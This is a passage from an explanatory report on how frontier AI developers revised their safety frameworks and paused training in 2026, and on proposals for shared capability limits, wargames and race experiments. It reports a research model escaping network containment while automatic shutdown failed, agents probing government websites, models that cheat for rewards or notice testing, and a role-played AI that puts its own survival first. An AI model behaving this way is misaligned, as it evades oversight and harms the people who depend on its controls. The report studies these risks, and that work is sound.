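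OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The first version had rated persuasion as critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's argument for the removal, reasoning that a developer is still responsible even if other parts of society help.

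The most controversial addition allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) noted that the company would thus consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* described this as a sign of growing competitive pressure, though OpenAI insisted that it would make any change cautiously. It would first have to confirm that the rival had released such a system and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It would then announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

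If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, with each staying slightly more careful than the one below it. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its rule for critical models. *Path to Astra*, which the company published on 1 September after the two-week training pause, confirmed the critical rating because, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards and then released it. The framework therefore caused a real but short delay, and OpenAI was deciding which safeguards were sufficient while it had a valuable model to release.

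OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for each stage of a model's life, including a review before staff could start using a research model. The 2023 version was much vaguer about internal use.

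### Google's framework and its weapons pledge

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" and set out regular tests to show when a model was approaching one. If that happened before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, so that the model did not reach the level without them. This was weaker than Anthropic's promise from the start, because a pause was only one of the options.

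In the second version of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. Google DeepMind's third version, in September 2025, added thresholds for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind widened the scope of its framework while weakening its commitment to act alone.

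Google made a more significant change on the same day as the second version, 4 February 2025, when it deleted a list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue. The list dated from 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published the list, which included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the deletion by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In place of the list, the company promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

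The pledge had lasted less than seven years. Keeping it required no tests or forecasts, since Google could tell whether it was building a weapon, and the pledge covered a line of business rather than a danger that might appear unexpectedly. Google had made it under pressure from employees, at a time when the company lost little by refusing military work. By 2025 the market was much larger and several competitors were already in it.

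### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

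The Seoul commitment is the broadest written promise of restraint in the industry, but each company chooses its own thresholds and nobody enforces them. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with it. The policy lets Anthropic go ahead when the overall danger from AI is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger from other systems. To do so, Anthropic must admit that the danger is high, explain its reasoning, and get approval from its board and its trust. The Seoul wording is loose enough that a lawyer could perhaps argue that Anthropic has simply redefined its threshold as the danger it adds.

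In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks it found against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would accept or said which capabilities would make it pause development. Unless a company names those capabilities, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its promise to stop.

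SaferAI graded documents, and a company can write a good document and ignore it. Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to checking conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of American pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that keeps its security measures secret would also score badly, so the low average may overstate how much companies neglect security.

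California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, made part of this system law. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, although they may amend it if they publish the change and their reasons. OpenAI (2026) met the requirement with a separate document and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately. If companies can be punished for breaking their own rules, they have a reason to put fewer promises in the enforceable document.

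### Why the promises changed

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments in February 2026, and that some now regard every developer's safety promises as worthless. On this view, developers make promises while the conditions for stopping are remote and loosen them as those conditions get closer. Developers reply that they specified the early thresholds badly, and that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful rivals.

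Bad specification explains Anthropic's October 2024 changes well. The company had listed the faults itself, nobody could measure the sixfold margin, and the new rules saved it little money. But bad specification does not explain the end of the promise to pause, because a developer that cannot measure a threshold can write a better one and keep the promise attached to it, as Anthropic did in 2024. It also does not explain the end of Google's weapons pledge, which was clear enough to follow.

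Competition is a better explanation for those two changes, and for OpenAI's clause on rivals and Google DeepMind's conditional wording. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had formidable rivals when it made the promise in 2023. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic also warned that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It could have kept the promise and used that exception if needed, so removing the promise in advance gave it more freedom than competition required.

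The best defence of the change is that the 2023 policy was partly an attempt at collective restraint. Anthropic had hoped other companies would follow its example, but by 2026 neither they nor governments had made comparable halts compulsory. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the governance researchers Williams and Freund accept some of this defence. They prefer honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it might not keep, but fear that other developers will now weaken their own promises.

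The timing supports the critics. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it had to meet it, dropped the promise to pause two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed an important threshold, and redefined another threshold when its measurements were close to the limit. Each change had a respectable reason, but if Anthropic had revised its rules only to improve them, some of these changes would probably have come when it had less to gain from them.

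Other changes count against the simplest version of the critics' view. OpenAI added costly monitoring and extended its controls to research and internal use after Astra and the July break-ins. Anthropic gave its trust new powers over outside reviews, and in November it declared a threshold met without waiting for proof, although doing so burdened the company much less than it would have a year earlier. Both companies now have more duties to test, monitor and publish, but their duties to stop have mostly shrunk or come to depend on what competitors do.

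The two explanations are compatible, because competition also makes a promise harder to keep once it starts to restrict the developer. A unilateral promise that the developer can rewrite is therefore weak evidence of what it will do under pressure, and so is the absence of a promise. Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for hacking, for example, but in November 2026 the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve protection against hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

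## Training pauses and proposals for shared limits in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not act. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company that year.

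Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how training goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair point about research, but the 2023 letter also proposed using the six-month pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Developers could have started on those rules in 2023, and they were still discussing them in December 2026.

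In 2026 much of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a 28 July copy of the staff statement's signatory list, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the first on the list. Within three weeks OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training.

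### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level of hacking ability.

The pause was narrow. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs to study how its models behaved, and it allowed Astra training and evaluations that met its new security standard. In mid-August, many other Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Jobs could restart only in stronger isolation from the internet and the company's other networks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring beyond the work it thought riskiest. It now expects staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

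OpenAI did not name the person or committee that ordered the pause. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra computing power. But the delay to its products was short. The company had launched Astra by early September, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

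Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, was therefore still developing stronger models during both of OpenAI's pauses.

### The wider pause in September

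A company that decides to stop a training run also needs shutdown controls that work. On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training to answer questions from a stored copy of the web got past the network restrictions and reached the live internet. In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that this could not happen. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

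OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further against simulated attacks. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment training. OpenAI says that by November, frontier training ran without live internet access and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

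The pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. The wider halt may have lasted less than eleven days. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided on it on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI made the decision itself, though lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

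OpenAI told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, which makes pauses sound like a routine part of development.

### Anthropic's delay, and what the halts cost

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model in order to improve security. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January.

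| Developer | What it halted | Length | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August, with no end date given | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most | A repair and further tests |
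| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Better security |

These halts show that a frontier developer can stop some work while its rivals continue. OpenAI twice stopped valuable work without a government order. Anthropic postponed a training run even though no publicly known accident had prompted it to.

All the halts of known length were much shorter than the roughly four months that separate the leading developers' models. Anthropic's six weeks would use up about a third of that gap. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote in November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They are probably right, since chips and researchers are expensive to leave idle. But the setback does not seem to have lasted, since by 22 November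 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and trained a newer, unreleased model.

Anthropic may have lost even less. Its shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, but were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious setback. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model is much more capable than Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anthropic could keep improving the unreleased model with reinforcement learning during the delay, which applied only to pretraining.

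As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have halted for several months, or to have let a rival overtake it by halting. Most of the conditions for restarting were engineering tasks, such as closing a gap in a network, that a well-funded company can finish in days or weeks. A developer that found a fault it did not know how to fix would face a much harder decision. The hold on OpenAI's largest run is the closest case, because evidence of alignment is harder to produce than a secure network. OpenAI has not said how much evidence would be enough.

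### What Amodei promises and what he asks for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and a sequel on 30 November. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. He adds that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic too, and that every developer should act as if the break-in had been its own.

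His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its controls on exports to China. In September Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

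In the sequel, Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

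| Subject | What Anthropic does now | What Amodei wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them employee-like access | A law requiring this of every frontier developer |
| Using a new model to improve the next | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Overall pace | Has delayed one pretraining run | Limits that companies and governments set together |
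| Other countries | Nothing of its own | Coordination with China, with export controls kept |

The 14-day waiting period restricts internal use, and it is longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic held before its staff began widely using an early version of Mythos Preview. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) still thinks it hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks he should have said 85. He assumes, optimistically, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the capabilities he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei proposes for the law would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on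 the delay, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely if they make the right choices. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". No other current frontier developer makes such a broad promise of restraint. But Amodei does not say what evidence would convince the company to stop, and the people who would have to be convinced have the most to lose from stopping.

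He also theorises that one company's caution can spread to others, which he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can apply the same pressure. This could work for measures that are easy to adopt and help with recruitment. It seems less likely to persuade a rival to stop training for a year, since many researchers join a frontier developer in order to train frontier models.

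Some critics agree with Amodei about the problem but not the solution. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks developers are more than a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down only at home would probably not be enough. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

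They disagree mainly about how difficult alignment is. If a year or two of extra work would make AI safe, an agreement among a few American companies could provide most of that time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, asked in a September essay for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and not cross it until they could better understand and monitor AI.

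The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average loss over all the tokens in a test is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used a test made of its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data.

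*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) and The Rupture Brief report some of the scores that OpenAI has now published. The last column converts each score into the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
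| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI's models gained striking new abilities, even though the differences between them look small. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that fluent conversation came first, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results in mathematics. Pachocki, the chief scientist, says he does not know which abilities will come next. He expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

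A limit of this kind could take effect earlier than OpenAI's safety framework did with Astra. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well before a training run, so they could agree to stop before anyone has the dangerous model. Pachocki adds that the score means the same thing no matter how much of the research is done by AI systems, unlike measures based on staff or working hours.

Developers would have to reach a concrete milestone to go beyond the limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knows how long it would take to develop one. OpenAI ended its pauses after engineers had repaired something. This pause would end only when researchers had solved an open problem, and no developer has yet waited for that.

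Pachocki did not say where the limit should be or when it should start. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, but the company has not said it will stop at any particular score if others refuse to. Altman and Pachocki have both said that a company's safety should not depend on what its rivals do. That position is hard to reconcile with a limit that works only if everybody adopts it, and with the clause in OpenAI's framework that lets it relax its requirements when a competitor does.

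Comparing scores between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's model divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,200, their scores, measured as loss per token, are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model appears to be several years more advanced. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but only if the companies also used the same test file.

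### Why Anthropic thinks one measure is not enough

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's scores going back to its first Claude. Each company tests its models on its own code, so he warned that outsiders should compare only how fast the two companies' scores fall.

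Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. The loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can also shift it by changing how they train or how they format the test. And if they are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that may be more dangerous, because models learn to cheat for rewards at that stage.

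To show how much the score misses, he set OpenAI's published losses beside Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o through better pretraining, while the reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss alone would have counted o3 and the later Claude models as almost no advance.

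This is good evidence against a limit based only on perplexity, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan are closer than they might seem. But Pachocki holds that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction, while Kaplan's figures show large gains from the later stage. Both could be right if reinforcement learning draws out abilities that pretraining makes possible. A workable limit would then have to cover both stages.

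Kaplan wants developers to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using more measures leaves fewer loopholes but gives companies more to argue about before anyone has to stop. A limit on computing power would be simpler but would also have a loophole. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that outsiders had tended to overestimate how much computing the training used.

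The exchange is a small step towards collective restraint. Two close rivals published data they had each treated as a core secret, and both said they wanted shared limits. Such signs of willingness can help in a stag hunt. But the companies have also shown each other roughly how fast they are moving, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues such knowledge can make a close contest more dangerous. On 7 December MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Pachocki said "we must establish a stopping point", but the two companies had not yet agreed on one.

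### Who could check, and who could compel

Rivals will not trust a shared limit unless somebody can confirm that each company keeps to it. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the main way to do this, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the company wants such evaluators to track: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations in November.

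The first results show how hard it is to inspect a company without exposing its secrets. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely state its overall conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That was a responsible decision if the evidence would help competitors, but a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic has slowed down must take METR's word for it. METR also found that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations. Evaluators can only observe and report, so managers would still decide whether to stop.

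The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could make it harder for a company to break its own rules unnoticed, but none of these deadlines requires any company to slow down.

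Competition law is also an obstacle to an agreement between companies, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. TechSpot reports that Altman's public backing for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Developers could try to avoid the problem by adopting the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, but each could then drop the limit at any time. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", which leaves it exposed to the same legal risk.

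A law would remove both difficulties, since companies that obey one are not conspiring and cannot simply opt out. Three serious proposals were before Congress in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but that requirement alone would not prevent them from training one or using it internally.

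The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Amodei warned in September that a swarm able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away.

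## Simulation games, experiments and surveys

No group of developers has yet had to keep to a shared limit on AI. Researchers have put other people in comparable positions, using role-playing games about AI and laboratory experiments with small sums of money. They have also surveyed AI researchers about how fast they would like the field to move.

### Role-playing the race

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Its facilitators ran 43 sessions in four years, with almost 200 hours of play. Teams consistently tried to gather researchers, computing power and data, so a team that held back could expect to fall behind. International agreements were common but often came under strain. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the simulated world less stable.

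TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The American players wanted to slow China's AI development but not their own. The facilitators have run 43 sessions, but they report recurring patterns rather than the number of teams that held back, so their account doesn't show how often teams did so.

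The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise based on *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. One recent version, which a Montreal group advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. In an earlier version, China had already stolen the leading company's model, so the company had little lead it could give up to work on safety.

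According to the organisers, most sessions of that earlier version ended with superintelligence, which the rules make likely. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler recalls a session with a dozen players in which AI abilities advanced at the pace of the published scenario. He played the AI, and a dice roll decided that it would put its own survival before humanity's good. The players could intervene, but the designers had made rapid progress the default.

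Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In one version of the project's exercise, the American president is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect a real president to be, and leads an international pause. One participant reported that the pause held and the humans won easily. In another session, the Chinese government was worried and competent instead, and the AIs won easily.

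Bargaining power explains much of the difference. The United States had more computing power and could expect to win a race, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned, and it could not even get Brazil to back its counterproposal. It also had only about nine months before superintelligence. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. One session of each kind proves little, but the results are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a slowdown becomes impossible once one of two governments denies the danger.

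In another session, the AI players refused to build more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. All of these AIs had goals that conflicted with those of their makers.

People with no background in AI safety have also failed to sustain a pause. In 2025, leaders of the animal movement played the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, in which an agreement to pause AI soon collapsed and the United States and China were close to a world war by the final turn. One participant noted that both runs of the game had ended in escalation between the two countries. This could reflect the players' view of world politics or the game itself.

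A game's opening situation can also affect how much participants discuss restraint. RAND has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics, and describes this work in *"Day After" AGI Games*. In one simulation, described in *Infinite Potential*, China has a crash programme to build advanced AI and an American company asks the US government for support. The participants debated what was holding AI companies back, and often recommended investing more. They might have talked more about restraint if the company had asked for permission to continue.

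A deeper problem with using these games as evidence about restraint is that players are supposed to do what a president or chief executive would realistically do. A choice to race therefore shows what the player expects of such people. No player's job or shares depend on the choice, and the facilitator has to make up the consequences quickly. The games are useful for finding obstacles to a pause, such as China's weak bargaining position, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a pause is.

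### A race for money

Laboratory experiments leave out most of the politics, but participants' choices affect their earnings, and researchers can count those choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

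Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback, which could happen only to a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference in their planned comparison of 60% and 90%. People often chose Unsafe even at 90%, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict who would.

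The rival's behaviour mattered more. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, seeing the rival play Unsafe multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This fits the stag hunt, but players' indifference to whether the risk was 60% or 90% fits the formal models badly, because players in those models weigh the danger against the prize.

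The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and it disappeared or slightly reversed for players who had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han ran these analyses only after their planned tests had found nothing, so somebody should repeat the experiment before a government relies on the result.

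Cutting corners in this game also endangered only the player's own winnings, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everybody. Developers could be more careful out of concern for others, or they could take more risks because others would bear most of the harm.

### Acting alone when others hold back

Some experiments remove the rivalry. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in groups whose members shared a goal but had different information. Their real-world example is horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. It took only one team to synthesise it and publish the genome, even though other researchers might have refused because of the danger.

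A simple game shows how such a group can go wrong. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. One person who follows the hint finds the prize 70% of the time. If five people each insist on B whenever their hint favours it, they find the prize only about 58% of the time, even though they have five hints. They do worse because, when the prize is in A, the chance that nobody insists on B is only 0.7⁵, or 17%.

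Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some were games for money with members of the public, while others gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. People often acted when their own information only slightly favoured acting, without allowing enough for what others might know. On balance they acted too often, as the theory predicts.

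However, people disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act even when acting looked desirable. This reluctance partly protected the group when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier developers are few and say they know the stakes. But the protection depends on feeling solely responsible, and an executive who believes a rival will build the same system within months may not feel that way. The participants also had no private reason to go ahead, unlike a company that can sell the result.

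### Paying to avoid a disaster

Researchers who study climate policy have designed games in which a group must give up money to avoid a shared loss. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of 30 six-person groups €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put up to €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, everyone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing everything they had left.

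A player who pays a fair share of the target, €20, has €20 left. In a group that misses the target, a player who pays nothing keeps €36 on average when the chance of loss is 10%, but only €4 when it is 90%. At 90%, everyone is clearly better off if all players pay their share and the group reaches the target, yet half the groups still missed it.

Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues ran a similar game in 2011 with a 50% chance of loss. The researchers set the first few contributions, which may be why more groups succeeded than in Milinski's version at the same risk. In some groups half the players were richer than the rest, and in some groups the players could announce how much they intended to give but didn't have to keep to it.

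| Experiment | Conditions | Groups that avoided the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski | 10% chance of loss | 0 of 10 |
| Milinski | 50% chance of loss | 1 of 10 |
| Milinski | 90% chance of loss | 5 of 10 |
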